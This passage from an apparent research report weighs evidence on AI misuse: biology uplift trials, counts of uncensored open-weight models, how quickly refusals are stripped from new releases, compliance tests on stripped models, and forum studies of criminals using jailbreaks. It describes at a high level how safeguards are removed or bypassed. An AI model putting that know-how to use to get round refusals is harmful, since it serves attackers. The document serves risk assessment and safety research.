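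Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect with models from 2025. They gave a range of computer-based tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours, to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Participants with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison.

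Most of those tests, however, were written questions of a kind that models already answer well on their own. Participants could do well by passing on the model's answers, and many would have scored higher that way, since models alone often outscored people using them. The result is convincing evidence that beginners can get specialist answers from a model, but much weaker evidence that they could use those answers. Despite safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information.

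Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, asked people with a little relevant training to plan attacks intended to cause at least 100 casualties. Some planned with a model from the start, some planned without one, and some wrote a plan alone and revised it with a model the next day. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used a model. The study confirmed that models meaningfully improved plans only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material. It did not confirm an improvement in biological plans, although graders sometimes rated the models' instructions as highly as an expert teacher's.

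Reflection ran a smaller experiment using only open models. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to plan how to recreate a dangerous virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. A specialist graded their plans against 14 criteria. Eight of the ten K3 users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. The K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but most of the K3 average came from one person who scored 56.

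Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The experiment can't support that, because it had only 20 participants and no comparison group working without AI. The averages also hide the strongest plans, which matter most because a single good plan might do harm even if thousands of others failed. The person who scored 56 may have been unusually able or lucky, and nobody has shown that the plan would work. A larger trial should report how often people produce strong plans as well as the average score.

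### The laboratory trial with 153 beginners

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Nobody knew whether such a model would help a beginner do laboratory work. The non-profit Active Site tested this, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

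The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with their safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on five tasks, including three core tasks modelled on the work needed to produce a virus. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

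Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The researchers had committed in advance to reporting this as their main result, and the difference was far from statistically significant.

The secondary results, however, suggest that AI helped. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference, but one such result among so many comparisons could easily be chance. The AI group also finished the cell task about six days sooner and did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled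 the data, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

So few people finished the core set that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 77 specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), which had produced forecasts of 12% and 27%. These forecasts were too high for both groups in the trial, but by much more for the group with AI.

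The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled a beginner's odds of completing the core set, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Even if AI tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance was 73%.

The trial's result, four successes with AI and five without, is about 0.4 times as likely if AI doubles the odds of success as it is if AI makes no difference. An analyst who initially thought the two equally likely should still give doubling a probability of nearly 30%. The trial is evidence against a large effect, but a moderate one remains quite plausible.

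Newer models might help more by making fewer errors. The models in the trial often recommended the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks. Participants may also have used the models poorly. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong. But people who used the models more did not succeed more often at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Some laboratory skills may be easier to learn by watching someone than by reading even accurate instructions.

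Laboratory trials are still rare. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with employees who had never done this kind of work. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. Until there are results from larger trials with newer models, the best laboratory evidence is about closed models that open-weight models have probably already overtaken on written tests.

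### Biological design models

Specialised models trained on biological data can predict how proteins and genes behave, and can generate new ones. Unlike chat models, they are mainly tools for people who already know what they want to design. Chan and colleagues report that researchers have used these models to create working viruses that infect bacteria. No published study has shown a working new human pathogen designed by AI.

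Developers share these models widely. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of the tools rated potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open. That percentage covers at most a few dozen tools, so one or two releases could change it noticeably. The analysis found no link between how useful a tool would be for misuse and how freely its developers shared it, so developers evidently were not holding back the riskier ones.

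Some developers remove dangerous material from the training data. The developers of Evo 2, a leading model, left out viruses that infect people, but other researchers recovered a modest part of the missing ability through further training. An attacker would have needed considerable expertise to do the same, though AI agents may reduce that need. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that agents make design models usable by novices, help experts test many more designs, and could help more people undo safeguards of this kind.

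An open-weight agent that can operate a biological design model may be more dangerous than either one's test scores suggest, so an observer who watches chat models and design models separately could miss the risk. The number of new design models is a weak signal. Almost as many were released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years, but most of that growth probably reflects ordinary research.

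### Signs outside the models

A biological attacker has to obtain physical materials, and suppliers may notice. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order and the customer's identity. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a digital design into a physical substance. A suspicious order would also be a good leading indicator, since it shows that someone has moved from talk to action.

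In practice, outsiders can see very little of this, and what they can see rarely shows which model someone used, if any:

| Sign | Who sees it first | Is it public? | Would it reveal an open-weight model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged DNA orders | DNA companies | Not routinely | No |
| Suspicious purchases of equipment or materials | Suppliers, sometimes police | Rarely | No |
| Requests to closed models | The models' developers | Selected cases | No |
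| Prosecutions | Investigators, then courts | Usually, but late | Possibly, if investigators recover the model or saved conversations |

Even a full public count of flagged orders would be hard to interpret. Legitimate researchers also order sensitive sequences, and the count would rise if research expanded or companies tightened their rules. It could also stay flat while the danger grew, because many screening systems look for similarity to known hazards and may miss sequences that AI has redesigned. A flagged order from a customer with no plausible reason to place it would be much stronger evidence than any change in the total, but companies and police have good reasons to keep such a case confidential.

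Developers' reports are the most accessible of these signs. In September 2026, Anthropic published examples of misuse it had detected on its own services, including several cases in which researchers sought help with biology that could be used for harm. Anthropic says it stopped the activity in every case. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* treats the report as clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI.

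That conclusion is sound for misuse in general, but the biology cases are more ambiguous. Anthropic acknowledges that beneficial and harmful work are often hard to tell apart, and a researcher who asks a risky question may mean no harm. Anthropic also chose its most notable and novel cases, so we can't tell from their number whether attempts are becoming more common. Regular counts made by the same rules would be more useful.

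A fall in suspicious requests to closed services would be hard to interpret, since the people making them may have moved to open-weight models. The signs are more informative together. If DNA companies flagged more troubling orders while closed services saw no increase in troubling requests, the customers might be using open-weight models, or they might not be using AI at all. Investigators would have to examine the customers' computers to find out.

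### Whether missing know-how still stops attackers

One side of the debate holds that information was never the main obstacle. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to put into words. An attacker also needs equipment, materials and time, and must avoid attracting attention. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, tried to use biological weapons in the 1990s and failed. The trial by Hong and colleagues fits this view. About 19 in 20 beginners failed to complete the core tasks with or without AI, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to find.

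Others argue that tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than it seems, and that AI is lowering it. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that makes this case and reports that current leading models can accurately guide a user through a demanding virology procedure. Hong and colleagues' own results partly support the argument. Specialists had expected beginners to struggle with growing cells, a skill people usually learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Machines can also do some of the handwork. In three laboratory experiments connected with *ABC-Bench*, a robot assembled DNA by following instructions written by an AI model.

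These findings are compatible because they concern different people and tasks. There is good evidence that complete beginners still fail at long sequences of physical work, at least with the models of mid-2025, and equally good evidence that AI gives beginners specialist information. But good instructions don't guarantee success in the laboratory, and laboratory robots help only people who can get access to them. For an untrained person acting alone, lack of skill and materials is probably still a larger obstacle than lack of information.

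It is harder to judge how much AI helps people with some training. Chan and colleagues expect them to gain more than novices do, because they can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers. They cite a gene-editing project in which junior researchers ran successful experiments with an AI system's help. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience in biology changed how much AI helped with growing cells. But they had deliberately recruited people with very little experience, so their trial could hardly have detected such an effect.

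## Models altered to stop refusing

Once a model's weights are public, anyone with modest skill and enough computing power can remove its refusal training. The laboratory results on hacking and biology matter more if versions that never refuse are easy to find and run. People publish many of these uncensored models, so outsiders can count them.

### Counting models and copies

The most detailed count comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs. The company searched Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, for repositories created between January 2024 and early March 2026. A repository is a page that usually holds the files for one model. The company used dozens of keywords, including Chinese and Japanese terms, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. It found 17,727 candidates. An AI model then sorted them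 and rejected 30.3% as irrelevant.

The remainder included 3,471 original uncensored models, each made by someone who had deliberately weakened a model's refusals, and 8,164 repackaged copies. Repackagers usually compress a model so it can run on an ordinary computer. The originals had an average of 2.4 copies each, but some had far more. Other people made roughly 1,800 copies of one account's 192 originals, about nine of each.

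Deleting an original leaves these copies in place, which makes the supply very hard to reduce. An account that had published 936 copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but the company says other people's copies of the same models are still in circulation. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 33% of the uncensored models it identified on Hugging Face had also reached at least one of five other platforms. A wave of deletions is therefore poor evidence that uncensored models have become harder to get.

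Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals took some knowledge of how models work internally. Then a program appeared that automated the process. The number of new original altered models rose from about 89 a month over the previous 22 months to about 338 a month over the next four and a half. About 44% of all the originals date from that later period. The number of people or groups making them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

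The program accounts for only part of the increase. People used it for 54% of the new originals in early 2026. If that share held throughout the four and a half months, people were making about 155 models a month by other methods, well above the earlier 89. Some of those 155 may have come from the program, since 21% of all the originals carry no sign of how they were made.

The jump in output is good evidence that removing refusals became easier, but much weaker evidence that more people wanted to do harm, because hobbyists and security researchers could use the same program.

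### Why applications grew before the supply did

10a Labs also searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. It classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that exploits the lack of safeguards. The other 1,232 could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

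The 25% (411 of 1,643 applications) is a rough figure, because a single AI model did the classifying and nobody checked its work against human judgement. The definition is also broad. The collection contains 257 cybersecurity tools and nine dedicated malware generators, so even if all of these were malicious, at least 145 of the 411 must be other kinds of application. And publishing an application doesn't mean that anyone uses it. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 GitHub "stars" (bookmarks that users give to projects they like), an average of only seven each.

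Programmers were publishing about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The acceleration began in mid-2025, several months before automation increased the supply of models. The supply may even have been growing more slowly then. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) noticed an apparent slowdown in the growth of uncensored models in data running to the end of August 2025.

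10a Labs attributes the growth in applications to easier installation. By mid-2025, a widely used catalogue of ready-to-run models had matured, and programmers could add one of its models to an application with a single command. The catalogue appears in the instructions for 43% of the applications, compared with 14% for direct downloads from Hugging Face. One family of uncensored models is used in 30% of the applications, mainly because the catalogue offers it by default.

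The explanation is plausible, but the timing alone can't prove it. Programmers were also growing more interested in running AI on their own machines and using AI to write more code, so applications built on ordinary models may have multiplied just as fast. Comparing the two kinds of applications would show whether the share built on uncensored models was growing. Still, a capable uncensored model becoming easy to install would be a better early sign of wider use than another thousand uploads.

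Ease of use also affects who can reach these models. 10a Labs found 110 applications that mention the messaging service Telegram, where a user can talk to an uncensored model without installing anything or knowing how the model works.

### Why the totals disagree

Several other counts exist, and they measure different things:

| Source | Date | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Published August 2025 | Models traced through links to known uncensored models and training data | 11,598 |
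| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories matching certain keywords, including copies | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Repackaged copies | 8,164 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Models listed as altered by one popular method | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged with any of three common terms | Over 6,500 |

The monthly output of new originals had nearly quadrupled by early 2026, although a reader could infer from the last column that the supply had fallen by almost half in a year.

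Keyword searches cause part of the confusion. Sokhansanj's search terms included "role-play" and "unlock", which can turn up models that nobody has altered to stop refusing. 10a Labs found that 30.3% of its own candidates were irrelevant. If the same were true of Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories, the total would fall to about 6,000. Keyword searches also miss uncensored models that aren't labelled as such.

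Lin and colleagues avoided this second problem by tracing which earlier models each model was built from and what data it was trained on. They tested a random sample of 84 models from their results and all were uncensored, so the true error rate is probably below 4%. But they count any model without proper safeguards, so their total includes base models that nobody trained to refuse, as well as models whose refusals someone removed.

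10a Labs separates copies of altered models from originals, while Sokhansanj counts every repository. Both approaches are reasonable. New originals show how many people are removing refusals, and copies show how widely and durably the altered models have spread.

NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports about 6,000 altered models on a single site in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. NPR counts only one method of alteration, which became more popular over the same period, so some of the tenfold rise must come from people switching methods. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives a figure of 6,500 for July, but it covers more terms, so the difference of about 500 does not measure growth over those two months.

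Download totals are even harder to interpret. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads of uncensored models, but one ordinary model of a popular size had 38.4 million by itself. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and someone who rents a fresh server for each session may download the same model many times. The total also leaves out 837 repositories without download figures and any copies shared elsewhere.

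The most downloaded model that Lin and colleagues collected had more than 19 million downloads. It was a base model without refusal training, and developers download such models to build all kinds of ordinary products.

A useful time series would apply the same search terms and definitions every month, separate original models from copies, and have people check a sample. Until one exists, the change within the 10a Labs data is better evidence of a trend than any comparison between sources.

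### Whether stripped models answer

Sokhansanj tested whether altered models answer dangerous requests, which a label on a website can't prove. The study gave 50 unsafe prompts, on subjects from fraud to election disinformation, to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. Compliance didn't vary consistently with the number of parameters, so a small model can comply as often as a large one, though its help may be worse.

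In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists from using the internet, ran a pilot benchmark of how models respond to requests for help with terrorism. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The models refused outright in 57% of cases and gave meaningful help, beyond what an ordinary web search would return, in about a third. In 15% of cases, they warned that the request was dangerous but still answered it.

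Two of the 27 were publicly available models that someone had altered to stop refusing. One complied with 89% of the requests and the other with 100%.

Each test consisted of one question and one answer, so the results underestimate what a persistent user could get from an ordinary model, which may answer after first refusing. The stripped models already answered 89% or 100% of requests, so persistence could add little or nothing. The pilot therefore probably overstates how much difference stripping makes to someone willing to keep trying.

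The sample was also small. If the responses were divided evenly, each model gave about 90, and the pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that the organisation had identified. It included only two models altered to stop refusing, which can't represent the thousands that exist. As in the biology refusal tests, a compliant answer may still be wrong or useless.

Tech Against Terrorism has a stake in the findings, because it designed and ran the benchmark and is urging governments and developers to adopt public benchmarks built by specialists in fields like its own. But the high compliance it found in the stripped models agrees with Sokhansanj's independent test. Its broader claim that a third of all responses gave meaningful help depends more on its own grading and choice of questions.

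### Removal from the most capable models

Most uncensored models have little to do with mass harm. Sokhansanj found that the most common size was about 8 billion parameters, and 41% of the repositories in the 10a Labs collection hold models with 3 to 8 billion. Models this small run on a home computer but are far less capable than GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. General chatbots are the largest group of applications (37%), and 92 applications (6%) offer sexual role-play or storytelling.

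The total also matters less to an attacker than the quality of the best model available. A plot may need only one capable uncensored model, and many weak ones would not replace it. A better indicator would track whether someone has removed the refusals from the strongest open-weight models, how soon after release, and how well the altered models work.

By July 2026, researchers had shown that refusals could be removed from Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Anthropic then removed them from GLM-5.3, and Stokel-Walker reports that the altered version complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. The cost of removal would not deter a criminal group. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts it at about $1,200, and Sokhansanj cites an earlier team that stripped most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200.

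GLM-5.3 is also much more useful to an attacker than the typical uncensored model. Vonk reports that it built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview.

Size still limits who can run such models. At the usual precision, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good home graphics card. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights would need:

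2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes

Running the model takes the combined memory of nearly 60 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. An organised group could rent the hardware, but a lone user would probably need someone else to host the model.

### Time from release to removal

Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. An AI governance researcher in Beijing, quoted by Baptista and Chen in a Reuters report, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for withholding a model's weights. Z.AI said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the effects of that training but not the screening and monitoring systems.

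The weights of GLM-5.3 came out on August 28. By August 31, a startup was advertising an altered version that did not refuse requests, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際* (2026). Defenders can do little in three days.

Kimi K3.1 Pro may also have been altered to stop refusing soon after its release. Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4, and by November 11 Stokel-Walker had found a version on Hugging Face whose uploader advertised it as unrestricted. The uploader's claim is weaker evidence than a test, because the uploader may have exaggerated or done a poor job of removing the refusals.

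The time between a model's release and the appearance of an uncensored version was a more informative signal when refusals were hard to remove. Now that an uncensored version of a strong model can appear within days, observers will learn almost nothing from another quick removal. They would learn more if repeated attempts to remove a capable model's refusals failed for several months, because its developer might have found a way to make refusals last.

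### Whether the altered models keep their abilities

An uncensored model is less dangerous if the alteration damages its reasoning. The startup selling access to the altered GLM-5.3 says the model keeps its ability to reason, code and carry out long tasks, but the company has a financial interest in saying so.

Independent evidence suggests that the damage is often small. In Sokhansanj's tests, 2.6% of the altered models' responses were nonsensical and 0.6% were errors, while the unaltered models produced neither. But these were short answers to simple requests. A hacking task may take hundreds of steps, and a slight loss of reliability at each step could make the attempt fail.

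Suppose that an original model completes each step of a 30-step attack correctly 99% of the time, and that removing its refusals lowers this to 97%. The numbers are illustrative, and they assume that one mistake ends the attack:

0.99^30 ≈ 74%

0.97^30 ≈ 40%

The altered model would look almost as good as the original in a short conversation but succeed only about half as often in the attack. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, so the actual difference might be smaller. Testing both models on the same simulated network would measure the difference directly.

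Methods also vary in quality. Stokel-Walker reports that the uploader of another altered GLM-5.3 says it still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. Anthropic's version refused none in the company's tests. Laboratories may therefore be testing more thoroughly altered models than the ones ordinary users find. However, OpenAI's test of gpt-oss showed that a skilled team can remove a model's refusals and keep its ability in biology.

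Removing a model's refusals changes less when the original model seldom refuses. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work either. Most of the open-weight models tested in biology also answered the majority of high-risk requests unaltered. Counting only uncensored models therefore leaves out the danger from capable models released with weak safeguards.

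### Access without the hardware

Hosted services let people use uncensored models without owning the hardware to run them. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on a major service that gives users access to many companies' models. 10a Labs later described a company that had commissioned an uncensored model and was selling access to it alongside ordinary ones. Other people had made 73 copies of the commissioned model, and 77 GitHub projects used it or the company's service. But at 24 billion parameters, that model was much smaller than the strongest open-weight models.

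The altered GLM-5.3 that went on sale in August 2026 was a larger step, because it let customers use a model almost as good at hacking as the best models without owning the hardware or knowing how to remove its refusals. The seller markets it for offensive hacking, testing organisations' defences and testing AI agents. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, objected that a US company was selling dangerous capabilities without oversight.

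Hosting also restores some of the visibility that is lost when people run models privately, because the host can log requests. The seller of the altered GLM-5.3 says that its models will not produce text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm, so even a service that advertises a lack of refusals can set limits. A careful attacker might therefore avoid such a service. The most worrying host would keep no records and operate where the authorities could not or would not demand them.

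### Versions built for cyberattack or biology

Some publishers now market altered models specifically for hacking. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber work, but Stokel-Walker found others still available in November. The makers of one said they had tested it on writing ransomware and other malicious programs.

These labels are easier to add than new abilities. 10a Labs found that the hacking applications in its collection ran on existing uncensored models. The applications' makers had added instructions, connections to other software and an interface, but had not trained the models further. These additions can still make attacks easier for people who could not have set up the model themselves, but they are not evidence that the model can do anything the original could not.

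No serious attack had been publicly linked to GLM-5.3 by October 6, more than five weeks after its release, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, cited in Blog Donweb's *GLM-5.3*. This is evidence against predictions of an immediate wave of disasters, but it is weaker evidence against slower or hidden misuse, because victims may take months to discover an intrusion and investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used.

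There is much less public evidence on biology. 10a Labs does not report a biology category among the 1,643 applications. This is mildly reassuring about what people share openly on GitHub, but someone preparing a biological attack would have little reason to publish an application there.

A much stronger warning would be an altered model that outperformed its original on an independent test of dangerous biological or hacking skills. That would mean the people who altered it had added or recovered ability as well as removing refusals. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a natural model to watch, because Moonshot lowered its hacking score by leaving cyberattack material out of its training. If someone published a version that regained the lost points, Moonshot's precaution would no longer limit anyone who could download and run that version.

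## What offenders and extremists discuss and try

An uncensored model is dangerous only if someone means to do harm with it. Offenders discuss their tools and methods on public forums, and some violent extremists leave records of how they used a chatbot. Researchers study these discussions and records for signs that people are trying to use AI for something worse than everyday crime.

### How researchers monitor forums

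Researchers who study forums first use software to copy posts into an archive, along with their dates and threads, and then search the archive for keywords. A search for AI terms usually returns far more threads than anyone can read, so some teams sort them with a topic model. This program represents each thread as a list of numbers and groups threads with similar content into topics. Researchers read some of the threads in each group, name the topic and count its threads month by month.

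Topic models are poorly suited to spotting something new. In the largest study of AI on criminal forums, a topic needed at least ten related threads, and the program put everything else into a leftover group. When the researchers checked the results against six boards devoted to AI, they found 43.7% of those boards' threads in the leftover group. A new and dangerous use of AI might well first appear in about five threads, which could easily go unnoticed.

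Reading by hand is slower but much better at distinguishing advertising from use. A seller's claim is weak evidence because sellers exaggerate. A buyer's review or complaint is stronger because it suggests someone tried the product. The best public evidence is a secondary market of guides, add-ons and paid support, which tends to form around tools that many people use.

Even careful readers can't always tell whether a post concerns a crime. Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues used an AI model to classify about 121,000 opening posts from a cybercrime forum's leaked database (*Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum*, 2026). The model classed about 26% as openly criminal and 41% as ambiguous. The posts date from 2015 and 2016, but the difficulty remains, because a request for help with a server looks much the same whatever the server is for.

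### The largest study of AI on criminal forums

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) draws on CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years of underground forums and chat channels. The title refers to two possible futures. In the "stand-alone complex", one person could buy an automated system that does the work of a criminal gang. In "vibercrime", AI coding assistants save time and bring in more beginners, but the business of cybercrime stays much the same.

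The researchers searched for AI terms and kept the 97,895 threads started between November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 10, 2025. They drew 300 at random and another 300 from across the topic model's clusters. They also used an open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, to add 2,603 threads about AI-assisted coding and hacking. Two researchers analysed the combined sample, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

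About 80% of the threads that gpt-oss-20b picked were relevant, or roughly 2,100 of the 97,895. Coding appeared to be the main criminal use of AI in the threads it picked, but other uses were far more common in the random sample. The model also had to label threads in which AI had helped someone overcome a barrier, which is what an early-warning system would look for, and it got these labels wrong almost every time.

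Hughes and colleagues found much interest in AI among cybercriminals but little disruption from it. Most cybercriminals already rely on ready-made scripts and rented services, so a lack of programming skill rarely held them back. People who could already program used AI to save time on ordinary tasks, while beginners got more from ready-made scripts than from AI. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new software vulnerability, and no serious malware on sale with a language model built in.

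AI made more difference to schemes that depend on volume. Spammers used it to fill websites with text and earn advertising money, and romance scammers used it to write messages and clone voices. One seller offered fake nude images of real women for about a dollar each. Most of these schemes still took a lot of manual work, and profits per victim or website fell as more people joined in.

AI models' refusals seem to have slowed criminals down. Until late 2024, sellers advertised chatbots supposedly built for crime, but Hughes and colleagues saw little discussion of whether anyone found them useful. The apparent makers of one admitted that it was an old open-weight model without restrictions and that anyone could get similar results elsewhere. Many users instead tried jailbreaks, requests worded to get around a model's refusals. From late 2024 they complained that a working jailbreak usually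 lasted a week at most. Discussion then shifted toward open-weight models running offline, where developers can't block jailbreaks, but these models were slower and much less capable, and they needed powerful hardware.

This finding about offline models may already be out of date. For a revised version of the study, the researchers read another 575 threads and extended the data to July 10, 2026. Kimi K3's weights came out later that month and GLM-5.3's in August, so the study can't show what criminals did once they could download much stronger models.

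The revision did find one clear change, which was that coding with AI had become common in the underground by 2026, although only people with existing skills used it effectively. The University of Edinburgh's summary of the research for general readers, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, therefore has too sweeping a title. The number of matching threads also nearly doubled, to 175,290, but interest may not have risen as much, because the keywords included everyday words such as "model" and "prompt" and the archive itself may have grown.

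Hughes and colleagues also doubt that uncensored chatbots will train many new hackers. Newcomers learn from other forum members and value the company and reputation as much as the knowledge, and many resent talking to a machine there. This is less reassuring about mass harm, because someone planning an attack alone has good reason to avoid other people and might prefer a chatbot.

### How a criminal technique grows

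To explain why so little had changed, Hughes and colleagues use a six-stage account of how criminal uses of technology grow, which Ross Anderson and others developed in earlier research. The last column below applies it to their findings:

| Stage | What happens | AI on the forums up to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preconditions | The technology exists and offenders can get it | Met, since chatbots and open-weight models are widely available |
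| 2. Barriers to entry | Offenders need certain skills or resources to begin | Lower for skilled users, but beginners still struggle |
| 3. Pathways to scale | Offenders compete to turn experiments into a business | Found in spam, social media bots and romance scams, with almost no discussion of AI in ransomware |
| 4. Bottlenecks | Something slows the growth | Manual editing, account bans and refusals |
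| 5. Weak defences | Defenders are absent or can't keep up | AI helps bots pass as human, but platforms keep responding |
| 6. Saturation | Competition or a shortage of victims sets a limit | Already visible in spam and romance scams |

In for-profit crime, observers can watch for sellers offering unskilled customers complete intrusions carried out by an open-weight model. Such an offer would mean that AI-assisted hacking had reached the third stage. Advertisements, guides and requests for support would probably appear while the business was still growing. Hughes and colleagues found no such market, and almost no discussion of using AI agents to run the everyday operations of cybercrime.

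This account of criminal markets is a poor guide to mass-casualty attacks. A criminal business needs repeat customers, but someone who wants to kill many people may need to succeed only once. That person still has to get past the barriers to entry, but doesn't need a market, so market saturation won't stop them.

### What other forum studies found

The smaller studies cover different parts of the underground:

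| Source | Where | Period | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sundriyal and colleagues | Nine communities on one dark-web forum | February 2018 to January 2026 | 373,024 posts and comments |
| Dupont and colleagues | 21 forums, some of them restricted | January to July 2025 | 163 threads |
| Sophos | Underground forums and Telegram channels | Examples up to April 2026 | Selected posts |

*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) found that only 0.30% of posts and comments about fraud, or 1,102, mentioned AI. Of these, 682 were in the hacking community and eight in total were in the communities concerned with defrauding banks and laundering money. Across the nine communities studied, AI mentions rose from fewer than two a month before ChatGPT's release to more than 25 a month afterwards.

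Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that fraudsters are taking up AI rapidly but unevenly. A count of mentions can't show that uptake is rapid, because it mixes use with news and gossip. It also can't show that bank fraudsters avoid AI, because someone who writes a scam message with a chatbot has no need to mention it. Novelty seems to drive some of the interest. In the community that trades stolen card data, where AI rarely came up, posts about it drew a median of eight comments, compared with four for other posts. In the hacking community, posts about AI drew no more comments than usual.

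For *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) had access to forums that admit members only by invitation or after vetting, which CrimeBB's open forums can't represent. Their search of a security company's archive returned 12,707 threads, and they kept 163 after reviewing summaries and applying exclusion rules. One of the three researchers works for the company, but the paper sharply criticizes security firms that exaggerate the threat from AI to sell products.

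Most of the experimenting involved mainstream chatbots, according to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*. Of the threads that mentioned legal AI products, 52.5% mentioned ChatGPT and 27.9% mentioned DeepSeek. These percentages are consistent with 32 and 17 threads out of 61. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights but also runs a chatbot, so the threads that mention it may not involve anyone running a model privately. Some participants discussed running open models offline for privacy and fewer refusals. Several warned that adapting a model for attacks took a long time even on powerful home graphics cards.

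Dupont suggests tracking the share of criminal products on sale whose sellers claim they use AI. Sellers have little reason to hide this, because the claim helps them compete. Dupont accepts that advertising does not prove adoption, but a sudden rise in the share could show where sellers think the demand is.

Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that since January 1, 2026, the security company's researchers have seen more offers to hire, or work with, specialists who can use AI for other criminals. A job offer is better evidence of demand than an enthusiastic post, because the advertiser is proposing to spend money. It also suggests that the advertiser lacks the skill to do the work. But Sophos gives no count of the offers, and an offer doesn't show that anyone took the job or did it well.

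The forum researchers and Sophos all found both excitement and scepticism about AI. Hughes and colleagues saw AI take hold in scams sooner than in malware, and Dupont expects that pattern to continue. The sources differ more on how organised demand has become. Hughes and colleagues found no market for AI services that run criminal operations, while Sophos reports growing recruitment of specialists. Both could be right, since a few groups may be hiring before there is enough business to support a market. Counting offers of these services every few months would show whether a market is forming.

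### AI in violent extremists' plots

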